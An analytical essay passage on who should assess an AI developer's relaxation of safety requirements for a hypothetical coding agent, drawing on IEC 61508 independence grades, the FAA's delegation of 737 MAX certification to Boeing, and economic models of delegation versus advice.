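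Whether that trade-off is good depends on the kind of error the assessment is meant to catch. Intertek describes independence as protection against self-confirmation bias, the tendency to find one's own work correct. If an engineer has overlooked a fault in a shutdown valve's logic, a colleague from a separate unit has no stake in overlooking it, and common ownership does little harm. Relaxing requirement A is different because the whole company gains from the launch. A separate unit would have no pride in the classifier team's work to protect, but it would share the team's interest in launching. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, relies on a comparable separation when it lets a unit of Boeing employees make certification findings for it.

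ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, has four grades of independence, I0 to I3. Under I0 a check is recommended but not required, and if a company does one, someone other than the author must do it. I1 makes this check compulsory. I2 requires someone from outside the team who reports to a different direct superior. I3 requires someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority, and it applies to the safety assessment of the most hazardous vehicle functions. A carmaker can satisfy I3 with its own employees. Release authority is the power to approve the product for production, so I3 separates the assessor from whoever makes that decision for the department, as well as from its engineers. The definitions in IEC 61508 do not require independence in release authority.

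### Grading the coding agent

A company relaxes a requirement by either rewriting it or modifying a system already in use. The consequence table covers the phases in which these changes happen, so it provides a way to ask how independent the assessor of each relaxation should be.

Suppose the developer wants to raise the limit in A from 0.1% to 0.5%. The safety function is the classifier's blocking of harmful requests, and it fails whenever such a request gets through. An attacker who gets this help might disable a hospital's computers or a town's water treatment, and several people might die. That puts A in the third column, where the choice is between an independent department and an independent organisation. The technology is new, the model is complex and the industry has few standard designs, so the factors favour an independent organisation. The grade would be the same if the attack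 could kill very many people, so anyone who accepts that several deaths are possible doesn't need to decide whether the toll could be that high.

A developer could dispute this reading by pointing out that most cyberattacks take money or data and injure nobody, and that the table has no column for financial loss. (The IEC scope statement of 1998 does mention serious economic consequences, and allows companies to use the standard to protect equipment or products.) The developer might also argue that the attacker would have got the same help from another company's model, so the classifier's failure changed nothing. The table covers the consequences if the safety system failed, which does not settle how much of an attack to attribute to one agent.

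According to a note to the table, companies should first define their own consequence categories, following good practice in their industry. AI developers have little settled practice to follow. A developer that defined the categories by physical injury and treated a typical cyberattack as minor would require only an independent person, such as the engineer from billing. Whoever defines the categories therefore largely determines the grade of independence required, much as whoever picks the weights determines which correction set is chosen.

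Relaxing D means keeping user data for longer than 30 days. If the data leaks, users may suffer embarrassment or fraud, but probably no injury, so the lowest grade, an independent person, seems enough. Even if a leak could get someone seriously hurt, for example by revealing their address to a violent former partner, X1 would apply because storing and deleting records is familiar technology, and an independent person would still be enough.

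That reading is also disputable. The agent tests software, so its transcripts may describe weaknesses that users have not yet fixed. Someone who stole them could attack the same hospital, which would move D to the third column beside A. An independent person would then no longer be enough, although the familiar technology might justify a department instead of an outside organisation.

The table is based on severity and leaves out likelihood. If a hospital's security staff cannot get help from the agent, they may fail to fix a weakness, and people may die in the attack that follows. B would therefore need the same independent organisation as A, even though relaxing A does outsiders eight times as much harm in the invented figures used earlier. The table would be useless for deciding which requirement to relax, but it has some merit as a rule for choosing the assessor, because the developer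 could not get an easier assessor by relaxing B instead of A.

### Failure rates and AI models

The SIL table is much harder to apply to the agent. The standard has one scale for functions that rarely have to act, and on that scale A's limit of 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000 demands, lies at the strict end of SIL 2. For functions that act often or continuously, the standard instead counts dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1, the most lenient level, allows at most one in 100,000 hours. If the agent received 1,000 harmful requests an hour and just met its limit, it would fail once an hour, 100,000 times too often for SIL 1. Many of those failures would lead to no harm, but somebody would have to estimate how many were dangerous.

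Such an estimate would also have to allow for attackers. Unlike a valve that sticks, a classifier can fail because someone searched for a wording that gets past it, and that person can use the wording again and pass it on. The failure rate measured in testing may then bear little relation to the rate a month after launch. The 1998 edition did not cover precautions against unauthorised people interfering with a safety system.

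The failure-rate approach also fits ordinary software poorly. Physical parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, but a programming mistake is a systematic fault, present from the start, and Lundteigen points out that reliability calculations cannot always include such faults. IEC 61508 deals with them mainly by requiring better methods at higher SILs. At SIL 3 and 4, for instance, it highly recommends systematic or computer-aided checks on the error-prone parts of a programming language, but nobody can check a trained model line by line in this way.

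Lundteigen believes the 2010 edition does not permit AI in safety functions at all. A model's specification is only implicit in its training data, reviewers cannot determine its behaviour by reading the code, and it may act unpredictably in situations its training did not cover. Her history of the field suggests this obstacle might not be permanent. In the 1980s many engineers doubted that programmable controllers belonged in safety systems, because software was less transparent than relays, easier to change, and could hide faults for years. Industry responded by developing the methods that became IEC 61508. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because those controllers ran programs that people had written and could inspect.

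The IEC is preparing a third edition of IEC 61508, but in July 2026 Lundteigen still treated the 2010 edition as current. In 2024, the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/IEC TR 5469, which she says identifies ways forward for using AI to develop safety systems, diagnose them and carry out safety functions. It is a technical report, which informs but sets no requirements, so it does not oblige anyone to use a particular grade of independence. Work has begun on turning it into a formal standard, but it is not yet known whether that standard will set its own grades.

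An AI developer could still adopt the consequence table immediately, because using it does not require a failure rate. Someone other than the launch team would have to define the categories.

### Assessors and deciders

Both tables set the level of independence only for "those carrying out the functional safety assessment". They also do not specify who pays the assessor, although Sammarco and Fries want the report to give the assessor's affiliations.

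The standard does regulate some decisions indirectly. In the 1997 text, for example, IEC required an analysis of what dismantling a system would affect before anyone could authorise it. Lundteigen describes the procedure for changing a system in use, which is meant to reveal any reason not to make the change. To change an alarm setting, the team may have to return to the original hazard analysis. If the coding agent's developer followed this procedure, it would have to reopen the estimate of how much harm attackers could do in order to raise the limit in A, and keep its reasoning on file. That would make it harder to set the outside cost of A too low without anyone noticing. But the tables set no minimum level of independence for the person who approves the change.

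There are also rules for temporary relaxations. When a safety function is out of service, the plant has to put other protective measures in place and monitor them until the function is restored. Under the same rules, a company suspending requirement C could not simply stop keeping transcripts for 90 days. It would first need another way to detect slow-moving misuse, perhaps an automated scan that ran before deletion. The company would still decide whether to suspend C, but an independent assessor could test whether the scan worked and recommend rejection if it did not. A later assessor would check what the company had done about the recommendation.

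## The FAA's delegation of certification to Boeing

Aircraft makers in the United States do much of the certification of their own aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate approves an aircraft's design, and each aircraft built to that design needs an airworthiness certificate confirming it is safe to operate. Boeing pays the employees who make findings for both kinds of certificate on its aircraft, so they resemble what IEC 61508 calls an independent department. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and several official inquiries examined how far this arrangement was to blame.

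### How delegation works

A federal statute lets the FAA delegate examinations, tests, inspections and the issuing of certificates to qualified private persons. The statute also lets the agency withdraw a delegation at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate.

For decades the FAA delegated certification authority mainly to individuals. A designated engineering representative was often a manufacturer's employee, but the FAA chose the engineer and dealt with them directly. In 2005 the agency created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gives that authority to a company. The company sets up a unit, selects its members and manages them under a procedures manual that the FAA approves. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009. Until autumn 2019 the unit's lead administrator was Beth Pasztor, who was also Boeing's vice president for safety, security and compliance in commercial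 aircraft.

Designated engineers already depended on their employer for their income and careers. The ODA system also gave the employer more control over their appointment and line management, the other two components of independence.

In a certification project, Boeing proposes how it will show that a design meets each regulation. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to leave to the unit. Boeing's engineers produce analyses and test results, and a unit member judges whether these show compliance. The FAA reviews the items it kept, oversees the unit and issues the type certificate. The unit therefore does an assessor's job, while the FAA keeps the formal power to relax a regulation by granting an exemption or an exception.

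The FAA delegates because it lacks the staff to check everything and because manufacturers know their new systems best. FAA (2026) gave the first reason when it returned some work to Boeing, saying its inspectors could then spend more time finding risks earlier in manufacturing. But a shortage of specialists also leaves the agency with few people who can check the work of Boeing's unit. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that a panel of international regulators found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" assigned to the MAX's new design.

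### MCAS and its single sensor

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Boeing put larger engines on the old 737 design and, because the aircraft sits close to the ground, had to mount them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft flew, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down in certain conditions by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

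Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 two managers, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a redesign that let it also act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a much more aggressive one. The FAA set up the review, whose 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities.

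The fullest account of what Boeing knew is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote using some 600,000 pages of records. They found that Boeing had redesigned MCAS to satisfy the FAA's requirements on how an aircraft behaves near a stall. The new version broke two of Boeing's own requirements, that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive or have any "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". The committee's findings do not suggest that anyone decided to relax these two requirements. After the redesign, Boeing did not analyse what would happen if one or more components failed, so it missed a chance to discover the conflict.

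MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing's classification of the hazard determined whether one sensor was enough. Under FAA rules, no single fault may cause a failure with catastrophic effects, and such a failure must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually read as less than once in a billion flight hours. The rules allow a single fault to cause a failure with only "major" effects, which can occur as often as about once in 100,000 flight hours. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, reported that Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major.

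The classification depended on how fast pilots would react. FAA guidance assumes that they respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds and called the result catastrophic. If airline pilots could take that long, the failure had to be classified as catastrophic, and relying on a single sensor was not allowed. Boeing considered the result important enough to include in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, although one slow reaction does not establish how quickly most pilots would respond.

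Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know about this test, or that MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. He had relied on engineers who did not report to him. After the MAX's first flight in 2016, Boeing gave him restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. He therefore lacked the information to judge the change and had a financial interest in the programme.

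Boeing also had a strong financial reason to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before switching from the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and 191 options, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. Avoiding simulator training became a design objective. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computed airspeed indicator like the one on Boeing's 787, and managers rejected it partly because it might have led to simulator training.

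### What the FAA knew

The committee's records show how far information about MCAS travelled.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to react to MCAS. At least four unit members later know of the result. | The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and training. A unit member agrees. | The committee found no evidence that the unit member told the FAA. |
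| March 2016 | Hours after managers approve the redesign, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. | Officials approve the removal. They learn of the redesign only after the first crash. |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a unit member raises concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation. Colleagues discount them. | The unit member does not pass the concerns on. |

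In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight. FAA (2021), a review of the MAX's return to service, lists reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second. People at Boeing had identified both problems before the FAA certified the aircraft. A unit member asked about the sensor in December 2015, and an engineer asked about repeated activation in June 2016.

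Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, and the committee accepts that some of the unit members' conduct did not violate any FAA regulation or guidance.

The FAA had also made itself less likely to find out. The New York Times reported in July 2019 that the agency had handed approval of MCAS to Boeing during the MAX's development, and that Boeing then did not have to share the details with the agency's engineers. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the international panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

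The FAA has to know which parts of a design are risky to decide sensibly what to delegate. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the Transportation Department's Inspector General as saying that the agency relies on the manufacturer to point out significant changes. Boeing did not point out MCAS. The arrangement gave the company influence over which of its own systems the FAA would examine.

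It is less clear how much Boeing deliberately hid. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the panel had found Boeing withheld key information from regulators and pilots. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, was more cautious in the covering letter and asked whether poor communication had been partly responsible. The House committee wrote of a "culture of concealment", but said it was unclear whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request to change the manual, even though the two came within hours of each other.

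### Requirements that gave way

The MAX's crew-alerting system is the clearest case of a requirement being relaxed openly. Since 1982, new airliner designs have commonly included a central display that reports faults and helps pilots prioritize them. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and treated the MAX as a changed version of it. Under the agency's Changed Product Rule, the changed parts of a design must normally meet the latest regulations, but the FAA can allow an exception if compliance would add little to safety or be impractical. Boeing argued that the display would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA agreed. The committee thought such a display might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

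This exception lets the decider weigh the manufacturer's expense against the harm to others. That is reasonable in principle, since a manufacturer might otherwise have to redesign an old aircraft for a trivial gain. But Boeing argued for the exception, and it knew more than the FAA about both the expense and how the cockpit worked.

Congress later relaxed a related requirement itself. In 2020 it barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without a modern alerting system, starting two years later. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions of the MAX by then. In December 2022 Congress exempted them, on condition that Boeing add another check on angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false warnings. Boeing benefited from this relaxation too, but elected politicians decided on it in a public vote.

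In two further disputes, FAA managers accepted Boeing's design against the advice of their own specialists. Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, who led the House inquiry, raised both disputes in a letter to the agency in November 2019. On the MAX, the specialists thought that debris from a failing engine could cut the rudder cables, and that Boeing had not protected them well enough. On the 787, they objected when Boeing removed copper foil that helped protect the wings from lightning.

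A manager who overrules a specialist may be right, because someone who studies a single hazard can give it too much weight. The FAA's own officials made these decisions, not Boeing's unit members, and the agency would have faced the same disputes if it had delegated nothing. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, many respondents thought senior leaders cared too much about industry's business goals. These were employees' opinions of their bosses, but they fit the pattern in Moore and colleagues' experiments.

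Boeing relaxed one requirement without telling the FAA. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017, five months after certification, Boeing reported to its software supplier that the warning did not work on most of the fleet because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing decided to leave the fix until 2020, when it planned to introduce a new version of the aircraft, and a unit member consented. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the first crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

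The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, later explained that safety regulations did not require this warning. But once it was part of the approved design, Boeing had to install it in working order. Boeing might have persuaded the FAA to accept a delay, perhaps with a notice to pilots in the meantime. Instead, Boeing made the decision itself without asking the FAA, and it left airlines with manuals that described a working alert.

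### Pressure on unit members

In 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its unit members. Among respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure", meaning pressure that interfered with their work for the FAA, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. The results do not show how many findings changed under pressure, and members who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond, or less likely because they were afraid. Still, the number of formal complaints would have been a poor measure of the problem, since more than a quarter of respondents worried about reporting pressure.

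Some members of Boeing's ODA unit also had to approve designs they had worked on as engineers, according to the Inspector General, quoted in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021). Under IEC 61508, they would not count even as independent persons. The Inspector General's main report on delegation, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (DOT OIG), concluded that Boeing's ODA structure did not ensure that members were adequately independent. The FAA's July 2026 announcement nevertheless described the unit as "an independent group within the company". Both descriptions can be partly true, because the unit may be separate from the design teams while its members still depend on Boeing for their pay.

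The FAA also came under pressure. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported the Inspector General's concern that engineers in the FAA office overseeing Boeing had conflicting duties, because they had to certify aircraft as well as supervise the Boeing unit. A separate Senate Commerce Committee investigation, ordered by its Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, found that Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests during the MAX's recertification. The tests measured how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and the original certification had relied on a wrong assumption about this.

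### The unit, the regulator and the flow of information

The unit's clearest failure involved the broken warning. A unit member knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft that did not match the approved design, and agreed to let the deliveries continue. More FAA inspectors might have found the fault, but the member could have reported it immediately.

The FAA failed in a different way. The committee found that it asked too few questions about the MAX's design and pilot training, and as of September 2020 it had not penalised Boeing over the warning. Protecting unit members better would not have changed the rudder-cable decision either, because FAA managers had already heard their own specialists' objection.

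FAA officials approved the request to remove MCAS from the manual mainly because they lacked information. They might have refused if they had known about the redesign. The committee found that even within the FAA, the offices responsible for different parts of certification communicated poorly. The Inspector General found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The international panel also recommended examining whether the ODA process could be made less bureaucratic, in case its procedures stifled communication. More paperwork could therefore make this problem worse.

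According to the Inspector General, Boeing and the FAA followed the certification process. The House committee took the crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the system itself was flawed. In his letter, Hart made the related but milder point that as aircraft become more complex, regulations will not cover every way their systems can interact, and compliance will not guarantee safety. An assessor who checks only for compliance can therefore miss a danger even when doing the job properly.

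### Reforms and the return of authority

In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. That year it also opened its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office to oversee delegation across the industry, as a 2018 law required. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve new ODA unit members selected by companies. It also restricts the delegation of work on safety-critical design features until the FAA has verified the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour, such as how quickly pilots will react.

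Two months later the FAA fined Boeing $6.6 million, mostly for failing to meet commitments it had made in a 2015 settlement. The other $1.21 million settled two cases that included allegations of undue pressure on unit members, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Moody's had estimated Boeing's profit on each MAX at $12 million to $15 million, so the whole fine equaled about half the profit on one aircraft. The old penalties were small compared with the $200 million Boeing stood to lose on the Southwest contract alone, though the 2020 Act allows larger ones for undue pressure.

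The Act also required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. After more than 250 interviews and a review of over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, the panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, describes a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Boeing had by then restructured its certification unit to protect members from retaliation. The panel thought this an improvement but warned that retaliation was still possible through salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed first, as quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* reports that some members told the panel managers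 had treated them differently or reassigned them. The unit was also losing experienced people.

The *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (FAA, 2024) makes 53 recommendations and assigns 44 to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA accepted all of them. The panel gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan, but the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, cut this to 90 days.

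The FAA's attempts to return authority to Boeing have been less reassuring. It renewed Boeing's ODA in 2022 for three years instead of the usual five, because it wanted improvements in areas such as interference and independence. In a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) in April 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that FAA officials had asked their superiors in August 2023 to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again, citing steady improvement in quality. According to the letter, the Inspector General later found that the FAA's own data showed quality getting worse. In January 2024, before senior officials could approve the request, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight.

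The letter also cited 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA. That number could reflect continued interference, greater willingness to report it, or both. The Inspector General had asked the FAA to set specific, measurable criteria before returning any authority, and the agency had agreed to do so by 30 September 2025.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June. In September, FAA (2025) announced that Boeing and the FAA would issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, starting on the 29th. The FAA compared the two sets of aircraft for eight months and found similar production quality in both. On 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft, while the FAA continued its inspections and audits.

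Alternating weeks allowed a fairer comparison than watching Boeing alone, because the two groups of aircraft came from the same factories at about the same time. But for that reason, their quality would probably be similar even if Boeing's unit members were less strict than the FAA's inspectors. A stronger test would have had both inspect the same aircraft, without seeing each other's results, and compared the defects they found. The July 2026 announcement contains no figures on defects.

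In March 2026 the FAA also made ethics training stricter. PolicyRisk's *FAA Rolls Out Mandatory Ethics Training for Aviation Teams* (2026) summarises the notice, which requires unit members to complete a course within 60 days of appointment and every year after that, or stop doing delegated work. Each company provides its own course and the FAA reviews the programme. The training covers how to report safety concerns, which might have helped the unit member of June 2016. It is less likely to remove bias, because the warnings that Babcock and colleagues tried did not remove it and because training does not change who sets a member's salary.

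### Whether delegation itself failed

The argument against delegation is that the conflict of interest persisted after every attempt to fix it. Boeing settled with the FAA in 2015, and its own survey found widespread pressure the next year. Congress changed the law in 2020, but in 2024 the panel found that retaliation was still possible. The House committee called the conflicts "inherent". If the committee is right, rules against interference will always fall short, because managers can affect an employee's pay and prospects in ways that are hard to prove.

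But taking the work back did not prevent the next failure. The FAA had withdrawn Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so FAA staff issued the 2023 certificate for the Alaska Airlines aircraft. Boeing had delivered that aircraft without the bolts that hold the panel in place. A final inspection cannot easily reveal a missing bolt behind a cabin wall, whether the FAA or Boeing carries it out. This supports the FAA's argument that its inspectors are more useful earlier in production.

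The MCAS record also shows how delegation can help. A unit member questioned the use of a single sensor nearly three years before the first crash, while the FAA's engineers barely knew what MCAS did. If the FAA had done all the work itself with the same number of specialists, it might never have raised the question. But the unit member was not obliged to tell the FAA and had no safe way to do so.

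Defenders of delegation can also point to aviation's safety record. In his letter, Hart gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and credits the FAA's certification process with a major role in that record. The FAA delegated work throughout that period, so flying can be very safe under delegation. But the record does not show that delegation caused the safety, because there was no comparable system without delegation. The international panel took no position on whether the ODA system was desirable in general.

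On balance, the evidence favours keeping delegation for work that the FAA understands well enough to check, but not relying on it for novel designs. The evidence that delegation works when unit members are protected and the regulator is well staffed is weak, because Boeing's unit has not yet operated under both conditions for long. The certificates that Boeing regained the authority to issue in July 2026 are also an easier test of delegation than MCAS was, because a unit member checks each aircraft against a design that the FAA has already approved, whereas MCAS required someone to judge whether the design itself was safe. Two of the Inspector General's 14 recommendations from 2021 remain open, one of which is for the FAA to update the Changed Product Rule, including its exceptions.

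### What carries over to AI companies

An AI developer could easily repeat the MCAS mistake. For example, it might assess the coding agent when the agent can only edit files, and later let the agent run programs on other computers. The failure rate in requirement A might stay at 0.1% while each failure becomes far more harmful. A rule that reopened the assessment whenever the agent gained new powers would guard against this, as long as someone other than the launch team decided what counted as a new power.

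The experience with unit members applies here too. An employee who tests the agent may notice a danger long before any outsider could. She needs a way to report it outside the company, and protection from retaliation in her next pay review as well as from dismissal. Whoever receives the report needs enough expertise to understand it and enough independence from the company to act on it.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Boeing's unit members spend much of their time checking that each aircraft matches an approved design. Boeing has shown it can do this work again, but AI hardly needs it because every copy of a model's weights is identical. The remaining work is judging whether a new design is safe, which is where the FAA's delegation did worst. AI also lacks aviation's accident investigations, which traced two crashes to one piece of software and one type of faulty sensor reading.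 If the coding agent helped an attacker, investigators might never learn which model had been involved.

The largest difference is the source of the authority. Boeing may not deliver an airliner for passenger service without certificates, and its employees can issue them only because the FAA lets them. This allowed the FAA to take back one task in 2019, leave the rest of the ODA in place, and return the task in stages. An AI company generally releases models on its own authority, so if its internal safety unit gives in to the launch team, a regulator has no delegation to withdraw.

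A law could create a similar delegation for AI by requiring approval before release and letting developers' own units grant it on the government's behalf. The government's threat to withdraw that authority would be more credible if it could do the work itself. When the FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX from Boeing, it had inspectors who could do the job, so Boeing could go on delivering aircraft once the grounding ended. A government without people able to test a coding agent could only halt its release, and it might hesitate to do so because that would keep the agent from cybersecurity defenders as well as everyone else.

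## When the developer's knowledge outweighs its bias

The main argument for leaving the decision with the developer is that it knows the system best. Its staff know how the classifier fails, and an outsider without that knowledge may do more damage through ignorance than the developer does through self-interest. The FAA delegates work to Boeing partly for this reason. Economists have used models that measure ignorance and self-interest on the same scale to work out when the argument holds.

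In these models, a principal who lacks information decides how much freedom to give an informed party who wants a somewhat different outcome. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the problem to the economist Bengt Holmström, who proved in 1977 that, in a simple case, the principal should let the informed party choose freely within a range. For requirement A, the coding agent's 0.1% limit on helping attackers, the principal is an outsider acting for the public and the informed party is the developer.

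### Measuring ignorance against bias

Let 0 stand for leaving A's limit at 0.1%, and 1 for raising it to 0.6%, the most that anyone proposes. The best amount of relaxation, *x*, is the one that does the least total harm to everyone, including the developer. Before seeing any evidence, an outsider considers every value of *x* from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the decider chooses *y*, the loss is (*y* − *x*)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The developer knows *x* but wants *x* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. If *b* is 0.2, it wants a limit 0.1 percentage points above the best one. Nobody can pay the developer to choose differently.

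An outsider with no evidence does best by choosing the middle of the range, 0.5, which means a limit of 0.35%. The expected loss is the average of (0.5 − *x*)² over the range, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

A developer with full freedom always overshoots by *b* and so loses *b*², or 0.040 at *b* = 0.2. In the model, it does better than an outsider who knows nothing whenever *b* is below about 0.289 (the square root of 1/12), so its knowledge outweighs its bias unless the bias is large.

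The outsider can do better than giving the developer full freedom by setting a cap, *c*, on the developer's choice. The developer hits the cap whenever *x* is above *c* − *b*, and the average value of *x* is then halfway between *c* − *b* and 1. The best cap equals that average, because any other cap would be too high or too low on average when it applied. Solving *c* = (1 + *c* − *b*)/2 gives *c* = 1 − *b*.

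The loss under this cap has two parts. When *x* is below 1 − 2*b*, the developer overshoots by *b* as before, which contributes *b*²(1 − 2*b*). When *x* is higher, the decision stays at 1 − *b* and the error is spread evenly between *b* too high and *b* too low, which contributes 2*b*³/3. The total is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or 0.029 at *b* = 0.2. The formula applies for *b* up to 0.5, where the cap fixes the decision at 0.5 and the loss is again 1/12.

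Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that no other binding rule does better in this model, even one that uses lotteries. A lottery could discourage exaggeration, but the harm from the added randomness outweighs that benefit.

| Who decides | Loss at *b* = 0.1 | Loss at *b* = 0.2 | Loss at *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no evidence | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
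| Outsider who hears only the developer's advice | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Developer with full freedom | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Developer capped at 1 − *b* | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

At *b* = 0.1 the cap hardly matters, and the developer might as well decide alone. At *b* = 0.3 the cap cuts the loss by 40%.

### Why asking the developer is not enough

An outsider could keep the decision and ask the developer what *x* is. If the outsider believed the answer, the developer would add *b* to it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased adviser whose claims nobody can check reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

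At *b* = 0.2 there are just two intervals, from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 1. The outsider chooses the midpoint of the interval the developer reports, which is 0.05 for "low" and 0.55 for "high". A developer who knows that *x* is exactly 0.1 wants 0.3, which is equally far from both. It prefers 0.05 when *x* is below 0.1 and 0.55 when *x* is above, so it has no reason to misreport the interval. The outsider's loss is the uncertainty left within the intervals, (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061. Once *b* reaches 0.25, a single message conveys nothing.

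In this model, whenever advice conveys anything, the outsider therefore does worse by keeping the decision and taking advice than by handing it over without a cap. With *n* intervals the loss from advice is 1/(12*n*²) + *b*²(*n*² − 1)/3, and with two or more intervals the second term alone is at least *b*², the loss from handing the decision over. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows more generally that delegation beats communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

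A neutral mediator helps a little. Goltsman and colleagues found that the best mediator adds noise to the developer's reports, so exaggerating leads less reliably to a higher limit. The loss falls to *b*(1 − *b*)/3, or 0.053 at *b* = 0.2, still well above the capped developer's 0.029.

Restricting the outsider's choices helps more. In *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) found that a principal who keeps the decision but commits in advance to a limited set of options can do better than one who delegates. If the outsider promises to choose only 0.29 or 0.71, the developer reports "low" when *x* is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the loss is 0.039, slightly less than the loss from giving the developer full freedom. The outsider must keep this promise even after hearing "low", when it would rather pick 0.15.

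Dessein also found cases in which the principal should give the decision to an intermediary. At an AI company, the intermediary could be a safety lead who wants 0.15 more than the best relaxation and takes advice from a launch team that wants 0.2 more than the best. The loss would be about 0.038, only slightly less than if the launch team decided. Letting the launch team decide but capping how far it can relax the requirement would reduce the loss more.

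### What an outsider needs to know

An outsider with its own evidence doesn't have to rely on what the developer says. Its loss is the mean squared error of its estimate, *v*. At *b* = 0.2, the outsider has a lower loss than the capped developer when *v* is below 0.029, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.17, or 0.09 percentage points on A's limit. The outsider can therefore be much less well informed than the developer and still make better decisions.

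If the evidence shows only whether the best limit is above or below 0.35%, the outsider picks the middle of the correct half of the range and loses 1/48, or about 0.021, which is less than the capped developer loses. The required precision depends on the bias. At *b* = 0.1, the outsider's typical error would have to be below 0.093, and knowing the correct half of the range would not be enough.

The outsider can do better still by using this evidence to set the cap and leaving the rest to the developer. If the best limit is in the lower half, the cap is 0.25%, and if it is in the upper half, 0.5%. The expected loss is 0.019, which is lower than if either party decided alone. The decision can therefore combine independence and expertise, provided the outsider sees enough of the company's test results to choose between two caps.

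The model also assumes that the developer knows *x* exactly, which makes full freedom look better than it is. The best limit for A depends partly on how the classifier fails, which the developer knows well, and partly on how much damage attackers do to hospitals and other victims, which it may know less well than a government does. If the developer's estimate has a typical error of 0.15, the loss from full freedom is 0.04 + 0.0225, or about 0.063. An outsider who could see the developer's tests and had good data on attacks might know more about *x* than the developer does.

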